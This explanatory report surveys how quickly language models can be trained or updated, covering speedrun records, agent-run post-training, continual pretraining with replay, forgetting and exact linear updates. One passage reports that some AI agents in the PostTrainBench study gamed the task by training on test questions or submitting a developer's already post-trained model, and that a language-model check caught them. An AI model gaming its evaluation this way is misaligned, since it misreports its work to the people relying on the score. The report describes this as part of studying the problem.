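Researchers have long done fast, complete training runs on small problems. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues at Facebook trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million labelled pictures, in one hour on 256 processors. For language models, the usual point of comparison is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

The modded-nanogpt contest uses the smallest GPT-2 as its baseline. Entrants train a model with at most 124 million active weights on eight H100s until its loss on FineWeb, a public web dataset, reaches 3.28. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the equivalent run took 45 minutes in early 2024 and 3 minutes by January 2025. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) described a record of 81.2 seconds. A post on X that appears in Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026) claims a further cut to 77.34 seconds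 in June.

Nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has a more demanding target, the average score of the largest GPT-2 on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. According to Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), OpenAI needed 168 hours on 32 Google chips in 2019, while nanochat beat the score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. Switching to a different dataset had cut the time to 2.02 hours by March 2026. A blog post by the software vendor Apidog, *train your own chatgpt*, gives 1.65 hours.

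The three-hour run used about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/150,000 of the Apertus run. Unlike any of the MLPerf pretraining tests, though, it was a complete training run that reached the quality of a model OpenAI once released.

A record time also excludes the work of finding the training recipe. Djdumpling's entry followed dozens of failed experiments. The successful one, a small change to how the model weighs earlier words, let the team drop 30 training steps and saved 0.6 seconds. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes work on a related contest that counts steps instead of seconds. Over two weeks, coding agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 processor-hours to get from 2,990 steps to 2,930. By comparison, a 77-second record run takes about ten processor-minutes.

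Nobody could search like that with full-size models, because a single run can take millions of processor-hours, so developers tune small models and extrapolate the settings. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, an analysis of the modded-nanogpt contest, warns that the contest misses effects that depend on scale, and that entrants also find tricks specific to the benchmark. A developer retraining on a growing dataset would have to keep extrapolating, because the best batch size and learning rate change as the data grows.

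### Ten hours on one processor

Post-training takes much less compute than pretraining, so it might be easier to finish in hours. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having AI agents do the post-training. Each agent received a pretrained model of 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one H100 GPU, ten hours and one target, such as competition mathematics or health advice. The agent had to find its own data, write the training code and submit a finished model.

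In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 had a limited time to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write code, and it collected about 203,000 examples. After 5 hours and 43 minutes, training was 38 percent of the way through the planned two passes over the data and had nine hours to go. It then timed out. The hardware was fixed, so the agent could meet the deadline only by using less data, and it cut the set to 20,000 examples. That run finished in time, and the model scored 28.7 percent on the coding test. A last run on 30,000 examples reached 37.3 percent.

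The best agent in that paper, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2 percent across all models and targets, compared with 51.1 percent for versions post-trained by the models' own developers. Without post-training, the models scored 7.5 percent, or 18.1 percent if the prompt included a few worked examples. Later agents scored higher with the same ten hours. *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper from November, reports 36.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.0 percent for its own system, which uses a library of more than 300 research papers to plan its training and changes one component at a time.

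Agents already beat the developers on narrow targets. In function calling, where a model has to produce a correctly formed command for another program, *TrainExplorer* averaged 92 percent, compared with 85 percent for the official versions. But Rank and colleagues point out that official post-training takes thousands of processor-hours because it has to cover conversation, reasoning, many languages and safety, while the agents trained for a single test. A high function-calling score after ten hours is therefore not evidence that safety training can be done in ten hours.

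Some agents also cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading and submitting a model that its developer had already post-trained. Rank and colleagues used another language model to detect this and gave such runs the untrained model's score. Anyone who automates fast retraining would need a similar check, since agents with a deadline and a single score to maximize benefit from these shortcuts.

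### Runs that take months

Large pretraining runs take months. Meta trained OPT-175B, a 2022 model with 175 billion weights, for two months on about 1,000 processors, according to a Meta logbook cited in Lockwood's notes on large-scale training. Training Apertus in 2025 would have taken about 90 days on 4,096 processors if the run had gone smoothly. Training a model with 405 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about 67 days on 16,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed. Meta used at most that many H100s for Llama 3.

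GPT-2 took a week to train in 2019, so runs became longer even as processors became much faster and more numerous. Developers used the extra capacity for larger models and more data. Lockwood notes that they decide beforehand how many tokens a model of a given size should see, rather than training until it stops improving. The length of a run is therefore partly a choice, and a developer who valued speed could choose a shorter one.

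It is unclear whether frontier runs are now getting longer or shorter. The examples above are all open models, and the latest is from 2025. There appear to be no public estimates of the compute used to train the closed frontier models of 2026, and without them outsiders cannot work out how long those runs took.

### Work outside the timed run

Benchmarks usually start timing once the data is ready. MLPerf entrants download a version of C4 that MLCommons has already prepared, and nanochat's official time excludes evaluation. A developer with a growing dataset has to collect new text, filter it and remove duplicates before each run. Filtering is easy to split across machines because software can judge each document separately, and old documents don't need filtering again unless the rules change. Removing duplicates is harder because the software must compare each new document with everything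 already in the collection. With enough machines, neither job has to take long, but people may also want to check what the filters let through, which can't be done in minutes.

Hardware failures become a much bigger problem when the same training is done in less time. Suppose a 90-day run has a failure every four hours, or 540 in total. To do the same work in ten hours, the developer needs over 200 times as many processors. If each one fails as often as before, there are still about 540 failures, but they come every 67 seconds. If each failure stops the whole machine for five minutes, the stops add up to 45 hours, which is 2 percent of the 90-day run but more than four times the planned length of the ten-hour run.

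Checkpoints pose the same difficulty. To restart training, a developer needs the weights and two running averages that AdamW keeps for each weight. For a 70-billion-weight model at four bytes per number, each checkpoint takes up 840 gigabytes. If Apertus's 1.1 million steps had to fit into ten hours, its checkpoints, saved every 250 steps, would come about eight seconds apart, and the storage system would have to write about 100 gigabytes per second throughout the run. A large data centre might manage this, and the developer could save less often but would then lose more work in each failure. Either way, a ten-hour run would need software that keeps training when a part breaks, because stopping and restarting would take too long.

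Reinforcement learning is a stage of post-training in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the better ones more likely. The new MLPerf test applies it to coding. Google reports that a model trained on 640 of its chips reached 76.5 percent on the test in 18.02 minutes, above the target of 69 percent.

More machines allow more attempts at once, but they don't make a single attempt shorter. The model writes each attempt token by token, and an agent that works on software has to wait for programs to run before it can decide what to do next. If an attempt takes half an hour, and training needs 100 rounds that each start with the model improved by the last, the rounds take 50 hours on any number of machines. Google's system generates code and trains at the same time, so the training chips were idle for less than 3 percent of the run.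 But the attempts then come from slightly outdated weights, and the method stops working well if the weights are too outdated. As developers train agents on longer tasks, each round takes longer, however fast pretraining becomes.

### Training with less communication

In ordinary training, all processors combine their gradients after every step, so the slowest processor and the network limit the speed of each step. In low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, each group of processors trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data for a number of steps before exchanging results. The software then averages the groups' weight changes, applies the average to a shared copy, and sends that copy back to every group. Exchanging every 32 steps, as in Min's experiments, cuts traffic between the groups by a factor of about 32.

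This makes it practical to combine distant data centres and so use more processors than one site can hold. It can also help with hardware failures. Lockwood describes a related approach, asynchronous training, in which the copies never all have to synchronise at once, so most of the machine keeps working when a processor or server breaks.

DiLoCo eases the limits that come from networks and broken hardware, but it doesn't reduce the minimum number of steps that must happen in a row. Each group still has to take its steps one after another, and each step takes as long as before. Adding groups puts more data into each exchange, which resembles using a larger batch and has similarly diminishing returns. DiLoCo also doesn't shorten the attempts in reinforcement learning.

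### The largest models trained in hours

The largest model trained from random weights with a documented training time of a few hours or less has about 20 billion weights, but that run stopped after a small part of normal training. The largest released model that a documented run of this length has matched is GPT-2, which has 1.6 billion weights, and the matching run used on the order of ten billion tokens. Updates to existing models within the same time have reached 671 billion weights, using a few billion tokens or fewer.

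Current hardware should allow much more. In ten hours, 8,192 processors at the speed Nvidia reported could perform about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is enough to train a 70-billion-weight model on 1.4 trillion tokens, a little under a tenth of the Apertus dataset, if the batches were large enough to limit the number of steps. Such a model would be useful, and a company with Colossus 2 could do more training in the same time.

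Even that result would cover only one dataset size. To support "however large", someone would have to train on ten and then a hundred times the data, add processors each time, and show that the training time stays the same while the model keeps improving. Speed contests fix the target, and entrants win by reaching it in fewer steps, often on less data. The fall from 45 minutes to 77 seconds therefore measures how much faster a model can reach a fixed target. Further falls would not show how training time changes as the dataset grows.

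## Experiments on updating a trained model with new data

The cost of an incremental update depends partly on how much replay the developer adds. With d new tokens, and with replay as a share r of the whole update, the training processes

d / (1 − r)

tokens. With 10 billion new tokens, that comes to 10.5 billion at 5 percent replay and 20 billion at 50 percent. By the compute rule, a 70-billion-weight model needs 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for the first update and 8.4 × 10²¹ for the second, which about 220 or 420 H100s could perform in ten hours at the speed that *Deep Ignorance* reports. The number of steps is no obstacle either. With batches of 4 million tokens, the updates take about 2,600 and 5,000 steps, or 1.5 and 3 hours at the 2.1 seconds a step that Min simulated on 4,096 processors.

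The size of the old dataset does not appear in the formula, but it could affect r, the share of replayed text. If a developer updates monthly and wants every past month to appear as often as the current one, then in month t the new text makes up only 1/t of the update. The formula then gives t × d tokens, as much text as all the months together. After ten years of monthly updates with 10 billion new tokens each, a single update would process 1.2 trillion tokens. The number of tokens per update stays independent of the size of the old dataset only if a fixed share of replay remains enough as the updates accumulate.

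### Why training on new data damages old abilities

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how training on new data can undo earlier learning. For an input of two numbers x and y, it predicts ax + by. It has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights equal to 1. The developer then trains it only on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. Since b is multiplied by zero here, the gradient changes only a, which rises to 3. The model now gets the new example right but outputs 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, but training on the new example alone cannot change b.

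Large models have the same problem because they use the same weights for many facts and skills. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes this sharing as the fundamental cause of interference between new and old knowledge.

Replay puts the old example back into the training data, and the gradient then moves b towards −1. Language model developers replay only a small sample of the old text, so experiments are needed to measure how much of the rest the model still forgets.

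Other methods add a penalty to the loss instead of changing the training data. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates how much each weight mattered for the old data and penalises changes to the important ones. In the toy model, both weights mattered. If the penalty is as strong as the loss on the new example, b stays at 1 and a rises only to 2, which leaves both answers off by one. A related method, Learning without Forgetting (LwF), penalises differences between the new model's outputs and the previous checkpoint's.

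Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, often to a tenth of its peak, and a model that continues training at that rate adapts slowly to new text. They can raise the rate again at the start of an update and lower it by the end. This helps the model learn the new data but also makes it forget more of the old.

### Updates compared with full retraining

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) combined replay with raising and lowering the learning rate. They trained models of 405 million and about 10 billion weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. They then continued training on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection with many of the same kinds of sources. For comparison, they trained other models from random weights on both collections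 together. Replayed text took the place of some of the new text, so the update always processed 300 billion tokens.

| Training of the 10-billion-weight model | Loss on old data | Loss on new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data only | 1.75 | 2.24 | 1.99 |
| Update without replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Update with 5 percent replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| Full retraining on both | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

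Without replay, the model lost about as much on the old data as it gained on the new. With 5 percent replay, it came within 0.02 of full retraining on average and used half as much computing, assuming the developer already had the first model.

Updates on less similar data needed more replay. When Ibrahim and colleagues updated the 405-million-weight model on 200 billion tokens of German, its loss on the English data rose from 2.17 to 3.56 without replay. With 25 percent replay it rose only to 2.33, and the average loss over both languages matched that of full retraining. They got poor results when they split SlimPajama by source and trained on one source after another, so they recommend mixing the sources in each update.

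Each of these updates was about as large as the original dataset, whereas a developer who updates every few hours would make a long series of small ones. Li, Armandpour and colleagues at Apple (2025) ran the closest test of this in *TiC-LM*, using a benchmark they built from 114 monthly crawls of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-weight model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then updated it once for each of the 113 later months. In the larger version of the experiment, the initial training and the updates used 440 billion tokens in total, which leaves about 2.9 billion per update. By the compute rule, eight H100s could do one of these updates in a little over three hours.

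The alternative was a series of seven models that the team trained from random weights, roughly one every two years. The table gives each method's loss relative to the last of these, the July 2024 model. Lower is better, and a negative number means the method did better than that model. "Current month" means the month a model had just trained on. For the retrained series, the "current month" figure comes from the latest model available, which could be nearly two years old.

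| Method | Tokens processed | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates on new text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| The same with LwF | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| The same with EWC | 440 billion | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Half replay, lower peak learning rate each month | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal shares of every month, lower peak each month | 440 billion | −0.003 | 0.050 |
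| Seven full retrainings | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

LwF had no effect on the excess loss on older months, EWC removed only about a third of it, and replay removed it entirely. Keeping replayed data at a fixed half of the training mix worked as well on older months as giving every month an equal share, and much better on current text. This is favorable for the cost formula, since r did not have to grow over 113 updates. Half replay also roughly matched the retrained series on older months and beat it on current ones, with 2.6 times less computing.

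The saving depends on how often the developer wants a new model. The July 2024 model trained on 220 billion tokens, half as many as the chain of updates, so a developer who wanted only that model would have used fewer tokens by training it from scratch. When the Apple team limited the chain to 220 billion tokens as well, the chain with half replay was about 0.025 behind on older months. Training a new model from scratch on 220 billion tokens every month would have taken about 19 trillion tokens in total, 43 times as many as the 440-billion-token chain.

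Full retraining also kept an advantage on some tests. The last retrained model averaged 50.6 on 22 general tasks, compared with 50.1 for half replay and 49.3 for half replay with a peak learning rate that fell each month. The retrained models were also better at predicting the documentation of NumPy, an older programming library that appears most in early crawls. For PyTorch, released in 2016, updating on new text alone worked better than retraining or replay, because much of the older text predates PyTorch. The right amount of replay therefore depends on the subject, but one model has to cover all subjects.

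### Updating recent open models

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open models of 1 to 8 billion weights once each, using web pages newer than the models' original training data. They did this on a single server with eight processors. They tested the models on questions drawn from daily news and on thirteen general benchmarks.

The average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose by 0.043 on questions about events after the original cutoff and by 0.027 on questions about earlier events. Average accuracy on the general benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of the original for every model. The gains may be slightly overstated, because the team tried several learning rates and reported the best for each model.

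The team didn't add any replay, but the crawls included some anyway. Only about 30 to 40 percent of the addresses were new, and the rest were repeat visits to pages from earlier crawls. A developer who trained only on user conversations or on a company's new documents would not get this protection against forgetting.

Many individual answers also changed in ways the averages don't show. After the update, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 corrected its answers to 26 percent of the true-or-false questions about earlier events, but got wrong another 9.3 percent that it had previously got right. Across 191 comparisons covering different models and training settings, Öncel and colleagues found that a model lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each additional one it gained. Some of these changes are probably due to guessing, which gets half of all true-or-false questions right. Still, an unchanged average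 is weak evidence that a model behaves as it did before.

Several of the results support short updates. Performance levelled off within the first third of training. Training on a carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens worked nearly as well as training on a broader set of 40 billion, and seven passes over the small set were no better than one. Adapters matched full updates once they were large enough. They saved memory but not time, because each step still had to run through the whole model.

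Öncel and colleagues recommend updating the model before post-training, so a developer who follows their advice has to repeat post-training for every release. In their experiments, the models retained the new knowledge after training on example conversations. Later training on preferred answers increased the gains in OLMo 2 but slightly reduced them in Llama 3.1.

The experiment shows that a single small update to a recent model doesn't necessarily damage its general abilities. It didn't include full retraining, so it can't show how much accuracy a developer loses by updating instead.

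The order of the training text may make later updates easier. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) describes an extra training stage for Gemma 2, a 9-billion-weight Google model, on dated records about people. Part of the data presented each person's records in chronological order. Afterwards, the model could overwrite outdated facts in fewer steps, and its accuracy on questions about current facts rose from 42 to 98 percent. The original model needed 1.3 times as many steps to overwrite outdated facts, and a model trained on the same records in random order needed 1.8 times as many. The records cover a narrow kind of knowledge, and it is unclear how the effect carries over to ordinary web text.

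Developers could also replay old text more selectively. Most methods draw old examples at random, which wastes training on those the model remembers well. *When to Review* (2026) uses a technique from flashcard software to schedule each old example separately, so that examples the model is likely to forget come up more often.

### Methods that limit or redirect the changes

Replay becomes less convenient as a model goes through more kinds of training, since the developer has to keep samples from every stage and balance them. Lin and colleagues instead tried to keep new facts away from the weights that old knowledge depends on. They replaced one middle layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a memory of a million slots, and each token reads only a few of them. To store a new fact, they counted how often the model read each slot while processing the new text, and compared these counts with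 those for 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text. They then trained only the 500 slots most specific to the new text and left the rest of the model unchanged.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 trivia facts that the model had to learn one after another. Each training step used 64 paraphrases of a single fact. They measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions.

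| Method | Fall in score on NaturalQuestions |
|---|---|
| Training all the weights | 89 percent |
| Training an adapter | 71 percent |
| Training selected memory slots | 11 percent |

The memory method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other methods. Selecting which slots to train was important, because training every slot that the text used still caused catastrophic forgetting. However, the 89 percent figure is weak evidence about monthly updates, because learning one fact at a time is a much harder test than training on a varied batch of web pages. Lin and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and adapters, but not with replay.

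Their model had the memory layer from the start of pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to existing models, so developers could adopt the method without a full retraining. In its tests, training the memory layers let the model adapt quickly with little forgetting, while training all the weights taught it little and badly damaged its performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

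Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) treats a model as a set of learning processes that run at different speeds. Its Hope architecture replaces the usual division into short-term context and fixed weights with a range of memory blocks that update at different rates. Slow blocks can hold older knowledge while fast ones take in new text. The paper reports better continual learning and better use of long texts. It also describes forgetting as a natural consequence of compressing information into a network of limited capacity, which suggests that separate speeds can control what a model forgets but can't prevent forgetting altogether.

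*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a paper from MIT, describes SEAL, a system in which a model prepares its own updates. The model reads a passage, writes training material from it and then trains on that material. Reinforcement learning rewards material that leads to better answers. When SEAL processed a series of passages, its performance on the earlier ones gradually fell as the updates accumulated. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent this, so the result does not show how well the approach could work with one. The method also takes a lot of computation, because SEAL has to train the model on each piece of material before scoring it.

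Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than training on examples that someone else wrote, as Shenfeld and colleagues argue in *RL's Razor*. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution that changes the model's output probabilities as little as possible. The model trains on its own attempts, so each step strengthens something it already does some of the time. This would help more with updates that teach a skill than with news, because training can't reward a correct answer that the model never gives.

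### Whether an updated model can keep learning

A model that retains everything it has learned could still become worse at learning new things. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues showed it in networks trained for a long time on a changing series of image problems, and found that smaller networks lost plasticity sooner. They countered the loss by periodically resetting units that had become nearly inactive.

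It was unclear whether this mattered for language models, which are much larger. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested models with 5 million to 314 million weights. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, then started again with English. After each cycle, the team trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how fast it learned, and discarded the copy.

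At first, practice with other languages made most of the larger models faster at learning Vietnamese. Eventually every model became slower. The smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and an 83-million-weight model after the seventh. The team fitted a formula to the point where the decline begins:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token stretches of training, and P is the number of weights, excluding those that represent individual tokens. A model ten times as large lasts about 6.7 times as long. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion.

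Extending the trend to a model with 70 billion weights suggests that its learning would begin to slow after about 60 trillion tokens. A model that had already trained on 15 trillion could then take in more than 4,000 updates of 10.5 billion tokens before reaching that point, which is nearly five years of updates at one every ten hours. This is only a rough estimate, because the model is more than 200 times as large as any in the experiment. The measured effects were also small; the largest model's gain from practice, for instance, was only a little over 1.5 percent.

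Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found the same decline in three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together. The decline therefore comes at least partly from long training, not only from changes in the data. They also found more inactive units and larger weights in many of the declining models, but no single measurement tracked the decline in all of them.

Other work supports the link with long training. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that 1-billion-weight models performed worse after fine-tuning (short further training for a particular purpose) if their pretraining had gone beyond 2 trillion tokens, but found no consistent effect at 7 billion weights. *EvoLM* (2025), which tested models of up to 4 billion weights, reports that the benefit of pretraining for later post-training levels off at about 80 to 160 tokens per weight,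 and that more pretraining sometimes makes the results worse. Some current models are already past that range. Apertus trained on about 214 tokens per weight, and the smallest Llama 3.1 on nearly 1,900.

In Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, the effect follows a formula. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion weights on general web text and then on code or mathematics, in more than 450 runs altogether. The loss on the second dataset followed

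loss = E + A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁)

where D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage, D₂ the number in the second, and the other letters are positive constants. A longer first stage gives the model a better start, through the first power of D₁. But it also brings the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each additional token in the second stage helps less. The same formula fitted when a quarter of the second stage was replay.

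For a short update, the better start should matter more than the slower learning. The formula predicts that a lightly trained model will overtake a heavily trained one if the second stage is long enough, but Liew and Kato's results were too noisy at that point to confirm it. They did see training from scratch overtake reuse in a different case, where they doubled the size of a pretrained model and continued training it on the same dataset.

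Öncel and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their six models. OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, which had trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, mostly learned more from the update than the Llama models, which had trained on up to 15 trillion. The models also differ in design and data, so this doesn't clearly show that longer pretraining caused the difference.

### The length of tested chains and the need to start again

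Most experiments stop after a few updates. The longer ones use small models or very small amounts of data.

| Experiment | Weights | Successive updates |
|---|---|---|
| Öncel and colleagues | 1 to 8 billion | 1 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 405 million to 10 billion | At most 7 |
| Li and colleagues at Apple | 1 to 3 billion | 113 |
| Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues | 5 to 314 million | Up to 384 stretches of training |
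| Lin and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 1,000 single facts |

The Apple chain covers more than eleven years of monthly updates. A developer making one update every ten hours would finish its 113 updates in 47 days. There appears to be no public test of a chain that long on a model with tens of billions of weights. None of these experiments repeated post-training after every update, as a developer of assistants would have to.

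The Apple results also suggest that the first training run has a lasting effect. The model trained only on the May 2013 crawl scored 48.5 on the 22 general tasks. Further training on all the later months at once, instead of one month after another, raised its score to 49.9, still below the 50.6 of the model that started from random weights in 2024. The order of the updates therefore can't explain this gap. The old starting point may explain it, although the difference is small.

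Some changes call for a new model even if the old one can be updated without forgetting what it learned. A developer who wants a different tokenizer or architecture can't easily reuse the existing weights. If a developer has to withdraw text from the training data, the reliable way to remove its influence is to go back to a checkpoint from before the model saw it. For text from the first weeks of pretraining, that means starting almost from the beginning.

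A developer could instead start each release from the same base model and train it on all the text that has appeared since. With 10 billion new tokens a month and 5 percent replay, the update at the end of a year would process 126 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of what Apertus trained on. For a 70-billion-weight model, about 2,600 H100s could do this in ten hours at the *Deep Ignorance* speed. Each release would be only one update away from the base model, and the compute needed for each update would depend on how much text had appeared since the last full retraining. The developer could spend the year training the next base model without delaying any release.

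## Ways to learn from data without a long training run

An incremental update takes thousands of small gradient steps because nobody has a formula for the best weights of a large network. A linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, has such a formula. A developer can use it to update the weights after each new example and get the same weights as full retraining would give.

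### Exact updates for linear models

Suppose each example has p input numbers, called features, and a target t. Write f for the list of features and w for the list of weights, so that the prediction is f·w, the sum of each feature times its weight. Training looks for the w that makes the total of the squared errors, (t − f·w)², as small as possible. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every weight is zero, which gives p equations:

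S w = v

S is a p-by-p matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the sum, over all examples, of feature i times feature j. The i-th entry of the column vector v is the sum, over all examples, of feature i times the target. The best weights depend on the data only through S and v, so the software can discard each example after adding its products to these sums.

The toy model from the previous section, which predicts ax + by, lost its old answer, 2 for (1, 1), when it learned a new one, 3 for (1, 0). Adding both examples to the summaries gives the equations

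2a + b = 5 and a + b = 2

with the solution a = 3 and b = −1. These weights fit both examples, with no replay.

Solving the equations from scratch takes about p³ operations. Recursive least squares, a method that Peng and Vidal (2025), in *Mathematics of Continual Learning*, trace back to Gauss, avoids this by storing P, the inverse of S, and correcting it for each new example:

1. Compute the error, e = t − f·w.
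2. Compute the direction of the correction, g = Pf / (1 + f·Pf).
3. Replace w with w + e × g.
4. Replace P with P − g(Pf)ᵀ, where the last term is the table of every entry of g times every entry of Pf.

No step takes more than a small multiple of p² operations. Suppose the toy model gets a third example, where (0, 1) should give 2. The current weights, (3, −1), predict −1, so the error is 3. P has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so Pf = (−1, 2) and g = (−1/3, 2/3). Adding 3g to the current weights gives (3, −1) + (−1, 2) = (2, 1). Full retraining on all three examples means solving 2a + b = 5 and a + 2b = 4, which also gives (2, 1).

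Peng and Vidal prove that this holds in general, provided the system starts with a small constant on the diagonal of S and full retraining uses the same constant. With 1,000 features, an update takes a few million operations, no matter how many examples the model has seen. The retraining claim is therefore true in its strongest form for linear models. The same formula with the signs reversed removes an example exactly, as long as the developer still has a copy of it.

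The new weights (2, 1) miss each of the three examples by 1, because no pair of weights fits all three. Peng and Vidal point out that when tasks conflict, the method averages their solutions, and the average may work well for none of them. Full retraining would have the same problem, since the model is too simple to fit the data.

In practice, rounding errors can also build up in P. The updates are hard to run in parallel, according to *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026), because each one depends on the P from the previous one. A developer with a large backlog can instead compute S and v in parallel.

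### Applying the method to the last layer of a network

Large networks are not linear, and S would be too big to use, with 4.9 × 10²¹ entries for a network with 70 billion weights. Developers can approximate a network with a linear model near its current weights, or apply the method to each layer separately, but neither gives exactly the same result as retraining. Peng and Vidal note that the layer-by-layer version reduces forgetting in experiments, though nobody has worked out mathematically how much forgetting remains.

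Analytic continual learning keeps the exact match by updating only the last layer of a pretrained network and freezing the rest. The frozen part turns each image or text into a list of features, and the last layer, a linear classifier, uses them to assign it to a category. When a new category appears, the classifier gains a new set of weights, and all earlier examples are labeled zero for that category. If the frozen part produces 8,000 features, S has 64 million entries, which fit easily on one processor.

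*GACL* (2024) reviews several versions of this. One combines data from separate sites by having each site compute its own sums and share those instead of the data. Earlier versions assumed that every batch of new data contains only new categories, which rarely happens in practice, and *GACL* aims to relax that assumption.

However, the match with full retraining applies only to the last layer, because retraining the whole network would also change the features. Suppose the frozen network learned to recognise fruit regardless of colour, and the new task is to separate ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. If a red and a green tomato produce the same features, no last layer can tell them apart, however many examples it gets. *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online* (2024) raises a related objection, that a system learning from scratch as it goes has no pretrained network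 to freeze.

Improving the frozen part changes the features of every old example, so the stored S no longer matches them. Rebuilding S means running all the old data through the new network. By the compute rule, this takes two operations per weight per token, compared with six for training, and the examples can be processed in parallel, so it could finish in hours on enough processors. But someone has to train the better network first. The method also depends on squared error. Language models train on the probabilities they assign to the next token, and no formula gives the best weights for that loss, even in the last layer.

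### Models that learn a table in one pass

TabPFN, a series of models from the company Prior Labs, predicts missing values in tables, such as whether a customer will repay a loan. Nearly all its learning happens before it receives the user's data. In pretraining, software generates artificial tables from random networks of causes and effects, and the model is trained to predict one column from the others. A user then supplies a real table as input. The model predicts the missing answers by comparing the rows that lack them with the rows that have them, without changing its weights.

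Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version pretrained on more than 8 trillion tokens of artificial tables. The company tested it on tables of up to a million rows with 200 features, 100,000 rows with 2,000 features, or 1,000 rows with 20,000 features. Taking in a million rows in a single pass, without preprocessing, took about 107 seconds on one H100. The default setting combines eight passes, which would take about 14 minutes if run one after another. If the software stores the intermediate results, each further prediction takes 0.1 to 3 milliseconds.

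TabPFN-3 beat gradient-boosted trees, the usual method for tables, on 13 datasets with up to a million rows, even when the trees had been tuned for eight hours. Prior Labs chose those datasets itself. On TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 datasets of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3 won 56 percent of its comparisons with a large ensemble of models tuned for four hours. Prior Labs ran both sets of tests, but others can repeat the ones on TabArena.

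The weakness of this approach is that its running time on large tables rises with the square of the number of rows, because every row with a known answer interacts with every other one. The computation for ordinary training rises only in proportion to the data. Scaling up the 107-second figure quadratically and ignoring memory limits gives about three hours on one H100 for 10 million rows, ten hours for 18 million, and 12 days for 100 million. A new row also changes how the model represents the existing ones, so fully including it requires another pass over the whole table, whereas recursive least squares needs only p² operations.

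Outside users have run into lower limits. *Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (2026) reports that the software's default checks reject tables with more than 10,000 rows or 500 features, and its experiments had to override them. In one experiment, each row was a small image with 12,288 pixel values, but the default settings allowed at most 6,400 of those values. Published limits also differ between sources. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists the previous generation, TabPFN-2.5, at 50,000 rows, while Prior Labs now gives 100,000.

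### Networks that generate adapters

A similar approach can change a language model's weights. It uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network, in this case an adapter. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* describes the aim as training the hypernetwork once, so that each later update takes a single pass that needs little compute.

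*Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) trained a hypernetwork that reads a short description of a task and produces an adapter for a language model with 7 billion weights. The hypernetwork trained on 479 tasks, with 128 descriptions of each, and was tested on benchmarks outside that set.

| Method | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 60.0 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 66.5 |
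| One adapter trained on all the training tasks | 71.9 |
| Adapter generated from a description | 73.9 |
| Separate adapter trained on each benchmark's own data | 75.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from training on the 479 tasks, since a single adapter trained on all of them scores within two points of the generated ones. The averages also hide a large gap on HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the most sensible ending to a passage. The generated adapter scored 66.5, while the one trained on HellaSwag's own data scored 92.6. A description can call up or combine skills that the two networks already have, but it contains no examples, so it can't replace data about something new.

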